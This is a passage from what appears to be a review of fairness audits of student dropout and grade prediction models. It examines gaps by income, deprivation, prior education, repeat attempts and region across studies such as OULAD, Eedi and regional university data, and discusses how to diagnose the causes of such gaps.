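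The gap was about five times as large at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where the larger of the two error-rate gaps was about 9 points. The models predicted a correct answer 11 to 12 points less often for eligible pupils, although the true difference was 7 points. A threshold can exaggerate a difference in this way even when the scores are right, because it puts pupils with slightly different scores on either side of 0.5 into different categories.

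AKT was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, but it also had the largest income gap. It was the only model that estimated the difficulty of each question. When Dang and colleagues removed that component, the AUC fell to 0.766 and the ABROCA returned to 0.018. Eligible pupils almost certainly still gained from the better model, though slightly less than other pupils, because overall AUC rose by about 4 points while the gap widened by only half a point.

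A small average gap can also hide larger ones. Dang and colleagues computed the income ABROCA separately for 195 mathematics topics. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance, and the highest was 0.122. The gaps in 39 topics remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Dang and colleagues treat this count as an upper limit because their test did not account for each pupil answering many questions. A university could find the same pattern across its courses.

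The same four models showed a gap by income on Eedi but none by home area on OULAD at a cut-off of 70. Area measures blur individual differences, which may explain the contrast. But Eedi also had far more data, with 117 to 180 predictions per pupil against 7 or 8 per OULAD student, and it concerns schoolchildren practising mathematics. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it does not establish that only income matters.

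The other study with a measure of the family's own finances, *Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025), is much smaller. It followed 215 students taking Advanced Placement statistics, a course that can earn college credit, at seven Indiana high schools. Thirty-three qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Students counted as at risk if they scored below 3 out of 5 on the final exam, and the sample did not include students who withdrew.

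The researchers trained four models at each of three stages:

- with background facts only, including earlier mathematics classes and the grade the student expected
- with practice and results from the first unit review assignment, in November, added
- with the second assignment, in December, added as well

Cheng and colleagues treated any gap below 20 percentage points as acceptable, so a model that detects 60% of one group and 41% of another would pass. By that standard, the models were roughly acceptable on lunch status after the first assignment, except that the gap in the share of students flagged was around 20 points. They recommend flagging students at this stage because it leaves time to help and later data did not clearly improve the predictions.

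The sample is too small to support a conclusion about lunch status. The test set held a quarter of the students, about 54 people, and about 8 of them qualified for the lunch programme. The published rates imply that a third of all students were at risk, so perhaps three to five of those 8 were. If four were, flagging one more of them would raise the detection rate by 25 points, which is more than the margin the researchers allowed.

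The results in the paper's tables are unstable. After the first assignment, the average detection rate was 32% in the main analysis by race and 68% in the analysis by gender. Both analyses used the same 215 students and the same four kinds of model before any adjustment, so the difference presumably comes from which students ended up in the test set. The paper's significance tests do not capture this variation because they compare averages over the four models, not over different samples of students.

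Cheng and colleagues also duplicated students from the smaller group until the groups were equal in size. For lunch status, this improved the predictions but widened the gaps between groups. The improvement is doubtful because, as they describe the steps, they duplicated students before separating the training and test data, so copies of one student could appear in both. Removing lunch status from the inputs made the predictions slightly worse and slightly narrowed the gaps.

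### Recent audits that left deprivation out

OULAD makes it easy to audit a model for deprivation, but several recent studies of the dataset checked other characteristics instead. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* (Wu, Duan and Luo, 2026) used data from the first four weeks of each course to predict withdrawal. The model had an AUC of 0.794 on 4,359 registrations from course runs held out of training. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 47.2% of withdrawals, and 72.1% of the students it flagged did withdraw.

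Wu and colleagues gave their model the deprivation band as an input but did not audit the model across bands. They audited it by disability, gender and age, which they treated as protected attributes and kept out of the model. The model flagged 24.1% of disabled students and 16.5% of others, but its detection rates for the two groups were close, at 50.4% and 46.8%, with an interval for the gap from −5 to 13.6 percentage points.

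The same test set, with about 1,140 withdrawals, could have supported a useful check on deprivation. If a third of the students who withdrew came from the most deprived areas, the audit would have had an 80% chance of finding a gap in detection rates of about 9 percentage points. The check should first exclude students who had already left, because the training and test sets together cover every registration in OULAD, including the thousands of students who withdrew before or during the first four weeks.

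da Silva and colleagues, who model the risk of withdrawal week by week, compared only gender and disability. Outside OULAD, *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* describes an audit of an early warning system in use at a college. Its auditors compared students by gender, age and residency, with no income group.

One reason to include deprivation in these audits is that protecting students' privacy could change which students a model's errors affect. Meng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Private Training in Educational Prediction Beyond Utility and Privacy Audit*. Their method limits how much any one student's record can influence the model during training, then adds random noise, to stop an outsider from working out whether a particular student was in the training data. A setting called the privacy budget controls the strength of this protection,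 and smaller budgets mean more protection.

They used OULAD to predict withdrawal or failure from registration facts such as previous attempts and credits, with a small neural network and a threshold of 0.5. They compared men and women and averaged the results over five runs:

| Training | AUC | Detection gap | False-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.661 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
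| Weaker protection (budget 10) | 0.649 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Medium protection (budget 5) | 0.649 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Strong protection (budget 1) | 0.644 | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |

Stronger privacy protection lowered AUC by less than two points but widened the gender gap in false alarms sevenfold. The choice of model mattered just as much, as a plain logistic regression with no privacy protection had a detection gap of 6.3 points and a false-alarm gap of 7.5 points, larger than any in the table. The protection also had little measurable benefit here, because the attack Meng and colleagues used to test it did barely better than guessing even against the unprotected model.

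The study tested only gender, so it is unknown whether privacy protection shifts errors towards students from deprived areas. It mentions small group size as one possible cause of the shift. If that is the main cause, students from deprived areas should be less affected than, say, students with no formal qualifications, because they are a much larger group.

### Whether grades and activity data shrink the gap

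The audits that did measure a socioeconomic gap compare as follows:

| Audit | Group compared | Gap in ranking | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, residential students | Financial need, first-generation status | Not reported | Present, size not stated |
| Verger and colleagues, OULAD | Home area | ABROCA 0.02–0.06, about chance level | Not reported |
| Dang and colleagues, OULAD | Home area | ABROCA 0.004–0.005 at a cut-off of 70, 0.032–0.039 at 40 | Not reported |
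| Dang and colleagues, Eedi | Family income | AUC 1.8–2.3 points lower | About 9 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Free or reduced-price lunch | Not reported | Mostly under 20 points, very few students |

There is little evidence that gaps shrink once a model can use a student's grades and activity instead of relying on background, though it is reasonable to hope so. Yu and colleagues found that removing the background attributes made no difference, but both versions of their model had first-term grades. They did not train one without grades, so we can't tell from their study what grades contributed.

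Cheng and colleagues designed their three stages to answer this question and conclude that activity data reduced bias, but their results do not show a steady decline in bias. In the main analysis, which compared students by race, the gaps were smallest after the first assignment and larger again after the second. With so few test students, that pattern could easily be chance.

Eedi provides the best evidence that using performance data alone will not remove a gap. Its models used only pupils' answers, usually more than a hundred per pupil, and still ranked pupils from poorer families less accurately. The gap was small, but an early warning model in week four has far less data.

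Elzayn and Goldin's unfairness budget is proportional to a model's mean squared error, so the fall in error from adding activity data gives a rough idea of how much that data might help. Predicting the average risk of 26.2% for every student in Wu and colleagues' test set would have given a mean squared error of 0.193. Their model, which used four weeks of clicks and marks plus some background facts, had an error of 0.141, which is 27% lower. The budget would therefore fall by about 27% for any group, including students from deprived areas, but some of that reduction comes from students who had already left.

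A direct test would need only the data that Wu and colleagues used. Someone could train one model on the facts known at registration and another on those facts plus four weeks of activity, then compare their detection rates in each deprivation band among students still enrolled on day 28.

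## What audits found for prior education, earlier attempts and region

Researchers have audited dropout models less often for prior education, earlier attempts and region than for deprivation. In the main study of prior education, two of three models ranked students in an "at-risk" group slightly less accurately, but prior education was only one of four criteria for that group. No published audit appears to report results separately for students repeating a course. Three recent studies compare regions, in the Philippines, Africa and Vietnam, and their findings conflict.

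### Prior education

Universities that want to flag students in the first weeks of term have little data except school records. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, by Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues, tested such a model at a private university in a Japanese city. The model predicted which of 2,457 students who enrolled in 2016 or 2017 would end the first term with a grade average below 2.0 out of 4, as about 19% did. It therefore predicted poor grades rather than dropout, although first-term grades had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with graduating on time. The inputs included gender, department, admission route, school grades, the school's national ranking, and tests in English, Japanese and mathematics that the university set just after enrolment.

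Japanese universities rarely record family income or parents' education, so the researchers chose four other risk factors with the help of university officials. A student with at least two of them counted as at risk.

| Risk factor | Students | Low grades, with the factor | Low grades, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,209 | 28.3% | 10.3% |
| Enrolled in department A | 205 | 38.0% | 17.4% |
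| Admitted for sporting or cultural talent | 110 | 56.4% | 17.4% |
| From a low-ranked school | 236 | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| Two or more of the above | 315 | 41.6% | 15.9% |

Among the factors that define the at-risk group, only school ranking concerns prior education. Half of all students are male, so most of the group are probably men with one other factor. The study gives no AUC for students from low-ranked schools alone, so the gap it reports does not show how performance differs by schooling.

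| Model | AUC, at-risk | AUC, others | Gap | Gap with 33 extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.67 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

(The gaps are as published, so rounding sometimes makes them differ by a point from the columns beside them.) A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Here its AUC was higher for the at-risk group than for other students, but Yanagiura and colleagues set the forest aside because its scores were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is a weak reason to distrust an AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A better reason is that the forest ranked the other 87% of students much less accurately than logistic regression did. Still, it ranked the at-risk students best of the three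 models, so even the direction of the gap depends on which model is used.

The gap may also be noise. The published standard errors are 0.01 or less, but they measure only how the results vary between random splits of the same students. The at-risk group contains about 131 students with low grades. A standard approximation based on the group sizes gives the logistic regression gap a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the range easily includes zero. Even the best possible model could well show some gap, because the four factors that define the group are also inputs. Students who all have at least two of these factors differ less on those inputs, which gives the model less to rank them by.

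The calibration result matters more for students. Logistic regression and boosting both underestimated risk for at-risk students with low risk scores, who were a fair share of the at-risk group. Such a student gets low grades but never appears on an adviser's list. Yanagiura and colleagues think this explains the lower AUC, but AUC depends on how students are ranked, and consistently low scores don't change the ranking within the group. More likely, the records lack some information about these students, which would cause both problems.

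The researchers then added 33 measures of skills such as teamwork, planning and self-control, from a commercial test that every first-year student takes about three weeks into term. At-risk students scored slightly higher on average than the others (2.79 against 2.60 out of 5), perhaps because sports recruits do well on such tests. The extra measures helped boosting rank students in both groups more accurately, raising its AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 for at-risk students and from 0.73 to 0.76 for the others. They did not make the model fairer, because the gap between the groups and the underestimation of risk stayed about the same. School grades and English scores still had the most influence on the model.

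Results vary among other enrolment models. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.77–0.78 using inputs that included the admission grade. It also reported some equity across groups in AUC and in generalised missed-student rates.

Evidence from the Open University is indirect. Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2020), in *Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, studied the errors of the university's weekly model of assignment submission. They analysed 38,073 predictions made with at least 85% confidence two weeks before the first assignment on 17 introductory science and technology courses. The model predicted no submission in 3,054 of these cases and was wrong in 383. It predicted a submission in the other 35,019 and was wrong in 1,507, so it missed 36% of all the non-submissions among these confident predictions.

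False alarms varied with students' qualifications. Among students under 37 whom the model confidently expected not to submit, but who became active on the course site in the last week, 101 of the 115 with A levels or higher did submit (88%), compared with 37 of the other 53 (70%). Hlosta and colleagues suggest that younger and better-qualified students can more easily succeed with a last-minute effort, while older and less-qualified ones may have less time. The 18-point difference probably overstates the gap, because the method searches for the splits that separate students most sharply. Because it covers only students who were already flagged, it also does not show whether the model misses more students with few qualifications, which matters more at a university with open entry.

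None of the audits described so far reports OULAD results by prior qualification. An audit that does should also check gender. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* reports that men in its OULAD sample were around 1.5 times as likely as women to have A levels or a higher education qualification, so a gap by prior qualification could be partly due to gender.

### Earlier attempts

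The lack of audits for repeat students is odd, given that every OULAD record includes the number of earlier attempts, which is directly linked to failure. One explanation is that researchers treat this number as a fact about performance, not background. *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, by Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, groups region and highest qualification with the demographic inputs, and earlier attempts with marks and credits. The classification is not settled, as Cohausz and colleagues note that another team had counted earlier attempts as demographic. Audits usually start from a list of protected characteristics, which leaves out anything classed as performance. Opoku and colleagues, for instance, gave their models the number of earlier attempts but compared students only by gender, disability, age and deprivation.

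The Open University's weekly model also uses an indicator for repeating a course, and Hlosta and colleagues do not give its accuracy for repeat students either. They emailed 527 students for whom the model had made confident but wrong predictions, and interviewed 27. Of these, 14 had submitted when the model predicted they would not, and the other 13 had done the reverse.

Two of the fourteen students were repeating a course they had failed. Both already knew the early material and had little need of the course site. Their low use of the site led the model to predict that they would not submit the first assignment, but both submitted it and later failed the course. Another student, who may have remembered some material from an earlier failed attempt, also submitted and then failed. All three predictions were wrong about the assignment but would have been right as warnings about the course.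 Hlosta and colleagues conclude that flagging such students can still be useful.

Other unusual study histories also led to wrong predictions. Eight of the 14 had started at least one other course at the same time, and two of them passed after dropping one. Five did most of their work offline or with outside materials. Among the 13 who did not submit, four were taking 120 credits, a full-time load, and postponed the course, and four had problems with student finance. The model used little of this information, although the university already held some of it, such as student funding records. The sample of 27 volunteers included only two or three repeat students, so it shows one way the model gets repeat students wrong but not how often it does.

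Whether repeat students are harder to predict is therefore unknown. There are reasons to expect it, but what follows is reasoning, not a finding.

Few clicks are probably a weaker sign of trouble for repeat students, and early submission a weaker sign of progress, because someone who knows the first month's material can submit the first assignment from memory. A logistic regression with one weight for activity and one for earlier attempts cannot capture this difference, because it applies the same activity weight to everyone. Suppose that 30% of active and 70% of inactive first-time students do not complete, and that the figures for repeat students are 50% and 70%. If there are few repeat students, half of them active, first-time students will determine the activity weight, and the model will score active repeat students at about 41% and inactive ones at about 79%. The average is right, but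 the model understates the risk of active repeat students by 9 points, and a threshold of 0.45 would miss all of them. Boosted trees can learn a separate pattern for repeat students if there are enough examples.

Repeat students may also be more alike than first-time students, because the group excludes those who passed at the first attempt and those who gave up for good. Even a model that used the records perfectly might therefore rank them less well. Results carried over from an earlier run of the course can add errors unless the analyst marks them as carried over.

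OULAD has enough repeat students to test for a gap in detection rates. A fifth of the file would contain about 850 repeat registrations, including about 450 non-completers if repeat students fail to complete at the overall rate. With that many, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 percentage points.

### Region: no gap in the Philippines

Švábenský, Verger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students*, studied 5,986 students at Ateneo de Manila University, a campus university that taught entirely online in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic. Students worked from home across the country, and the researchers expected poorer internet connections outside the big cities to affect the predictions.

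The researchers computed 27 inputs from 48.7 million records of activity on the course site, such as the number of files opened and the gaps between submissions. The models predicted whether a student's next grade would be below the average for all graded work, about 72% of the available marks, so again the outcome is not dropout. Of nearly 212,000 grades, 36% were below that average. Region was not an input, and the researchers inferred it from where each student usually connected.

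The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.75 overall and these results by region:

| Region | Students | AUC | MADD | MADD expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 4,816 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Rest of Luzon | 580 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mindanao | 138 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Visayas | 131 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Abroad | 49 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

A third measure, the F1 score, was also similar in every region (0.78 to 0.82). It combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of real cases that the model finds. Švábenský and colleagues concluded that no region was treated unfairly.

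The MADD values, computed here for each region against all other students, show no sign of a regional difference. They are higher for the smaller regions, but chance inflates MADD most in small groups. The last column is a rough estimate of the MADD expected if region made no difference, assuming about 35 grades per student, a tenth of the students in each test fold, and scores spread evenly over 101 steps. The measured values follow these chance values closely.

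AUCs in the small regions varied by up to 0.04 between test folds, so the results rule out large AUC gaps between regions but not a gap of 0.02 or 0.03. The study does not report detection or false-alarm rates by region.

### Region: gaps across African countries

Cock, Lallé and colleagues, in *Bias in MOOC Completion Prediction*, examined a five-week open online course in project management, taught in French in 2022. Of the 912 learners in their data, 460 lived in 23 African countries and 452 in Western Europe or North America. The models used weekly counts of actions on the course site, but not the learner's country, to predict who would pass.

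| Model | AUC, African learners | AUC, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every input as independent evidence, ranked African learners no better than the other models did. It seems to favour them only because it ranked other learners much less well.

Within Africa, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.82 for the north, 0.75 for the west and 0.73 for the centre. Its AUC was 0.87 for countries with a high Human Development Index (a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy) and 0.74 for countries with a low one. No model had an AUC above 0.8 for any country with enough learners to analyse.

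Several of these groups are very small. The high-development group has 28 learners, of whom about 8 passed, so the margin of error on its AUC is around 17 points. Even the 6-point gap between African and other learners has a margin of about 6.5 points. Cock and colleagues report significant differences, but their tests compare results across weeks and test folds that reuse the same learners, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The literacy results also look doubtful, because the "very high" literacy group matches Senegal in size, pass rate and most results, and Senegal is not among Africa's most literate countries.

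Cock and colleagues also found large MADDs and interpreted them as bias, because they held that a model's scores should not vary by country when country is not an input. But about 29% of the African learners passed, compared with roughly half of the others, so even accurate scores would differ between the two groups.

The AUC gaps are harder to dismiss because they point the same way for the two more accurate models. Cock and colleagues offer plausible explanations but did not test them. African learners interacted less with the videos, and those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo interacted least. Educators have reported poor connections in Burkina Faso, a need for offline access in Senegal and little experience of remote study in Ivory Coast. Someone who downloads a lesson and studies it offline leaves few clicks, much like the Open University students who worked from printed books.

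### Region: more missed students from rural Vietnam

Of the three regional studies, only *Using Explainable AI to Diagnose Institutional Inequality in Student Dropout* predicts dropout from a university. It covers 2,680 computing and engineering students at a regional university in the mountainous north of Vietnam. About 22.5% dropped out, meaning they left permanently or stayed away for more than two consecutive semesters. A logistic regression used 18 variables about grades, credits and failed courses, but not ethnicity or home region.

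| Group | Students | Average risk score | Missed-student rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, ethnic majority | 1,024 | 0.23 | 18% |
| Urban, ethnic minority | 318 | 0.27 | 22% |
| Rural, ethnic majority | 876 | 0.31 | 26% |
| Rural, ethnic minority | 462 | 0.38 | 33% |

Living in a rural area raised the missed-student rate by 8 percentage points for majority students and 11 for minority students, about twice the increase from belonging to a minority.

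The rural minority students had the highest risk scores, yet the model missed the largest share of those who dropped out. This is unusual, because a group with higher scores normally has a higher detection rate at a shared threshold. It may be because many of these students leave over money or distance, which grades and credits do not show until too late. The study does not report false-alarm rates or AUCs by group, which could confirm this.

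The manuscript's figures also need caution, partly because it still has blank placeholders where the overall AUC should be. The average score works out at 0.29, well above the 22.5% dropout rate. The researchers did not calibrate the scores, and they gave dropouts extra weight in training, which pushes scores up. It is also unclear whether the missed-student rates come from all 2,680 students, most of whom the model had trained on, or only from the 15% held back for testing. If dropout in each group is roughly in proportion to its scores, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points using all students and 25 using only the test group.

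### Why the regional studies disagree

| | Philippines | African countries | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "region" means | Island groups and the capital | Countries and parts of a continent | Urban or rural home area |
| Outcome | Next grade below average | Passing one short course | Leaving the university |
| Inputs | Site activity | Site activity | Grades and credits |
| Outcomes across groups | Similar | 29% pass, against about half elsewhere | Average scores from 0.23 to 0.38 |
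| Measures by region | AUC, F1, MADD | AUC, MADD | Missed-student rate |

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Groups with equal AUCs can have different missed-student rates, so the Philippine and Vietnamese results could both hold for the same model. The Vietnamese measure is more informative about whether regional students get help, despite that study's weaknesses.

The size of the regions also matters. Mindanao contains large cities and remote villages, and a model could do badly in the villages without lowering the regional average much. The Vietnamese comparison separates urban from rural areas and shows a gap between them. Countries are larger, but they differ in schooling, languages and infrastructure in ways that parts of one country may not.

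A model has fewer chances to go wrong when the groups being compared have similar outcomes and habits. The Philippine students had all won places at the same university, and grades were distributed similarly in every region, so students from the provinces may have been less disadvantaged than other people from the same provinces. The online course was open to anyone, and pass rates differed greatly between its African and other learners.

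The Philippine and African studies both relied on activity data, so using it does not by itself explain the disagreement. The studies probably differ in how well activity reflects study. Nearly everyone has to use the site when a university moves all its teaching online, whereas some people in a voluntary course will do most of their work elsewhere.

None of the three studies trained a model in one region and used it in another. Each trained one model on all students together, which serves small regions better than using a model trained without their students. Švábenský and colleagues cite American research in which models of school pupils' emotions, trained separately on urban, suburban and rural pupils, did not transfer well between those groups. They also cite a comparison of the United States, Costa Rica and the Philippines in which models worked better for students from the country they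 were trained on. But models can also transfer well. Yanagiura and colleagues describe a 2023 study of dropout at four institutions, where models trained elsewhere did only slightly worse than local ones and fairness between groups stayed about the same. A university that buys a ready-made model should therefore test it on its own regions. It should also test the model on students from abroad, because the Ontario replica that McConvey and colleagues built had a higher missed-student rate for them than for Canadian students.

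### Regions of the United Kingdom

No published audit appears to compare a model's performance across OULAD's 13 regions. Riazy and colleagues trained six kinds of model on the dataset and compared students only by gender and disability. Their best model was 96.8% accurate, but its inputs included the number of assignments submitted, apparently over the whole course, which nearly reveals who had stopped studying. The models predicted that disabled students would pass at between 0.67 and 0.87 times the rate of other students, compared with an actual ratio of 0.77 in the test data.

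The Philippine study's findings may not carry over to the Open University, which also teaches one national student body online but has open entry, so its students may vary more from region to region. Student finance could also produce a gap between nations. Several of the students interviewed by Hlosta and colleagues failed to submit work because a loan came late, and the university has since begun adding funding data to its model, including whether the English, Scottish or Welsh fee applies. OULAD has no funding data, so a model trained on it could miss students with late loans more often in one nation than another, though this is a guess that has not been checked.

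An audit could use OULAD to compare detection rates by region, but the test would not be very sensitive. If an auditor held out a fifth of the data, an average region would have about 265 non-completers. That would give an 80% chance of finding a 9-point gap in detection rates between that region and the rest, or a 12-point gap after correcting for thirteen comparisons.

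## Finding the cause of a gap and deciding what the model may see

Researchers who find a subgroup gap usually suggest an explanation, such as poor internet connections or late student loans, but seldom test it. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more records helps if a group is too small for the model to learn from, but not if the records leave out the reasons its students withdraw.

### Five causes and how to test for them

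Once an auditor has ruled out sampling noise, five possible causes of a gap are worth testing. The auditor can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and measuring the gap again, because each cause would lead to a different result.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome means different things in the two groups | Repeat the audit with another outcome | The gap shrinks, grows or reverses |
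| Students or courses changed between cohorts | Compare held-out students from the training runs with students on a later run | The gap appears only on the later run |
| The groups have different base rates | Reweight one group to the other's mix of risk scores | The gap disappears |
| The model had too few examples | Retrain with a quarter, half and all of the group's records | The group's AUC is still rising at the end |
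| The inputs carry less information for one group | Let the model treat the group's inputs differently, then add new inputs | The group's AUC rises only after one of these changes |

The outcome is tested first because the other four tests rely on it being correct. Pan and Zhang, in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, predicted whether American pupils had ever dropped out, so a pupil who left and later returned would count the same as one who never did. OULAD has a similar problem, because some students who withdraw are only postponing the course. An auditor can count how many withdrawn students in each group register again for a later run. If 30% return in one region and 10% in another, "withdrawn" means something different in the two regions. The count will miss anyone who returned after 2014.

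A gap can appear when the cohort changes. Suppose the model detects 60% of non-completers in both groups among held-out students from 2013, but 60% in the first group and 50% in the second among students from 2014. Something changed for the second group, perhaps the first assignment or the kind of students who enrolled. Repeating the test on several later course runs shows whether the change lasted. The auditor needs a lot of data to compare gaps between cohorts, because the difference between two gaps is noisier than either gap.

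Different base rates tend to move the two kinds of error in opposite directions. The models in *Inside the Black Box* missed 65% of White and 73% of Asian students who did not complete a degree, but only 28% of Hispanic and 33% of Black ones. They also wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students who succeeded. A shared threshold would produce this pattern if Black and Hispanic students had higher base rates of non-completion. Pfohl and colleagues proposed a reweighting check that shows how much of a gap is explained by differences in the groups' mix of scores. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2 and 0.7, reweighting the less deprived students to the more deprived group's mix raises their detection rate from 70% to 93.3%, which closes the whole gap. But a model that ignores useful information can also pass this check, so the last two tests are still worth running.

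To test whether a group has too few examples, the auditor retrains the model with different numbers of the group's records while keeping everyone else's. More records would probably help if the group's AUC keeps rising, say from 0.70 to 0.74 to 0.76, but won't if it goes from 0.74 to 0.75 and stays there. *Inside the Black Box* warns that predictions for underrepresented groups are also less stable. An auditor can check this by retraining on resampled records and measuring how much each student's score changes. In OULAD, too few examples is an unlikely cause of a gap for students from deprived areas, who make up about a third of the file, and a more likely one for students with no formal qualifications.

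Inputs may be weak for a group because the model applies the majority's pattern to everyone or because the records lack the information it needs. For example, a logistic regression may give repeat students' clicks the same weight as other students' clicks. If so, letting the model learn a separate click weight for repeat students would raise their AUC. If it doesn't, the information is probably missing, and the auditor can try adding inputs such as funding status or whether a mark came from an earlier attempt. If nothing works, the remaining gap may be the smallest that the university's records allow.

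### When a group's behaviour is the problem

A group's share of the data may matter less than how differently its students behave from other students. Cock, Saltini and colleagues studied this in 2024 in *Investigation of behavioral Differences*, using click records from two science-learning programs. One was a simulation of light passing through a solution, used by 254 vocational pupils in a country with several language regions. The other was a tug-of-war game played by 1,746 middle-school pupils in two countries. A neural network used the clicks to predict which pupils needed help.

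The simulation's model performed about equally well for both language regions. The game's model had an F1 score more than 0.1 higher for the smaller country, although the AUCs were almost the same. If group share caused the bias, both models should have performed worse for the smaller group, which made up 30% of pupils in the simulation and 27% in the game.

Cock and colleagues then examined the 16 values in one layer of the game's network. Among pupils with the same level of understanding, 15 of the values differed by country. In the larger country, none of the 16 separated pupils who needed help from those who didn't. The researchers concluded that the network had learned mostly from the group with the most distinctive behaviour, whatever its size, and called this "signal bias".

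The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The game had seven times as many pupils as the simulation, so the same test would find more statistically significant differences there even without signal bias. The game's errors also followed the base-rate pattern, with fewer false alarms in the smaller country and fewer missed pupils in the larger one. About 52% of pupils in the smaller country needed help, compared with 74% in the larger one, and a shared threshold could produce much of the gap without signal bias. Cock and colleagues say it is an open question whether signal bias occurs in much larger datasets.

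A dropout audit can test whether a gap between groups comes from differences in how students study. The auditor sorts students by study pattern (steady, only before deadlines, or mostly offline) and, within each pattern, compares the share of dropouts the model misses in each group. If the gap disappears, the model is missing more dropouts with a certain study pattern, and that pattern is more common in one group. If the pattern is offline study, a better input for it would help everyone who studies that way, including students outside the group.

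### Leaving the group out

A university also has to decide whether to give the model the group itself as an input. Yu and colleagues found that leaving out four background attributes made no significant difference to accuracy at one American university. Cohausz and colleagues tested the same question on four public datasets. They trained models on background facts only, on study records only (marks and activity), and on both. These are their results for boosted trees:

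| Dataset and outcome | Measure | Simple guess | Background only | Study records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,411 Colombian engineering students, exam score | Error (lower is better) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Two Portuguese secondary schools, final grade | Error (lower is better) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 480 pupils, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan, grade band | F1 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
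| OULAD, pass or fail | F1 (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Background had some predictive value in the first and third datasets, but added almost nothing once a model had study records. Cohausz and colleagues' explanation is that background affects results mostly through the study record. If living in a deprived area leaves a student less time to study, their marks will already reflect that, so the postcode adds little to the model's predictions.

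Leaving out background inputs doesn't remove the difference between groups. On OULAD, Cohausz and colleagues compared the predicted pass rates of students with different prior qualifications. The lowest group's rate was 61% of the highest group's when the boosted trees had background inputs, and 65% when they did not. The model can therefore largely reconstruct the difference from marks and clicks. This comparison ignores actual pass rates, so it cannot show whether a ratio of 65% is unfair.

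Leaving an attribute out may occasionally widen a gap between groups. In the Portuguese data, removing the background inputs widened the difference between pupils with short and long journeys to school, and the ratio of their predicted grades fell from 0.87 to 0.80. The data has only 1,044 records, so this change could be due to chance. Cohausz and colleagues suggest that background can distort an input without affecting the outcome. For example, students in a region with poor broadband might click less but study just as much. A model that includes region can learn to discount their low clicks, but one without it will treat them as a sign of trouble.

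The OULAD result has limits for dropout prediction because Cohausz and colleagues excluded students who withdrew, and their inputs apparently covered the whole course. Their review of earlier work suggests that background matters more when a model has few marks or little activity data, as it would at enrolment. F1 can also miss what background adds, because predicting that everyone passes already scores 0.81, and a background-only model could rank students better than chance without beating that score.

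Pan and Zhang made the same comparison for 17,332 American pupils, predicting dropout from information from the start of ninth grade. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.786 with gender and race and 0.787 without. Removing the two attributes raised logistic regression's AUC from 0.713 to 0.744 and its detection rate from 49.0% to 60.4%. Two extra inputs should not hurt a simple model that much. They probably did because Pan and Zhang trained it partly on synthetic dropouts, made by blending the records of real ones, and categories such as race do not blend well. Both versions included family socio-economic status, so the study did not test removing measures of disadvantage.

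### One model per group

A separate model for each group could learn that group's own patterns. In *Learning Analytics and Fairness*, Bayer, Hlosta and Fernandez (2021) tested this on the Open University's weekly model of assignment submission. Using data from the university's 14 largest courses, they trained boosted trees on 35,067 students from 2018/19 and tested them on 32,538 from 2019/20, stopping in January 2020 to keep the pandemic from affecting the results.

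| Group | AUC, one model | AUC, separate models | Missed-student rate, one model | Missed-student rate, separate models | False-alarm rate, one model | False-alarm rate, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.859 | 0.829 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Black | 0.874 | 0.841 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| White | 0.877 | 0.878 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Female | 0.871 | 0.870 | 51.9% | 51.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
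| Male | 0.888 | 0.881 | 44.2% | 45.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Disabled | 0.859 | 0.847 | 49.1% | 50.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Not disabled | 0.882 | 0.880 | 49.7% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

(Here a missed student is one who did not submit and whom the model expected to submit.)

Separate models helped only White students, and only slightly. AUC fell most for Asian and Black students, by about three points. This is probably because a separate model for a small group discards most of the training data, so it can't learn from patterns the groups share. Separate models also had little to add, because the single model already had ethnicity, gender and disability as inputs and could learn different patterns for different groups.

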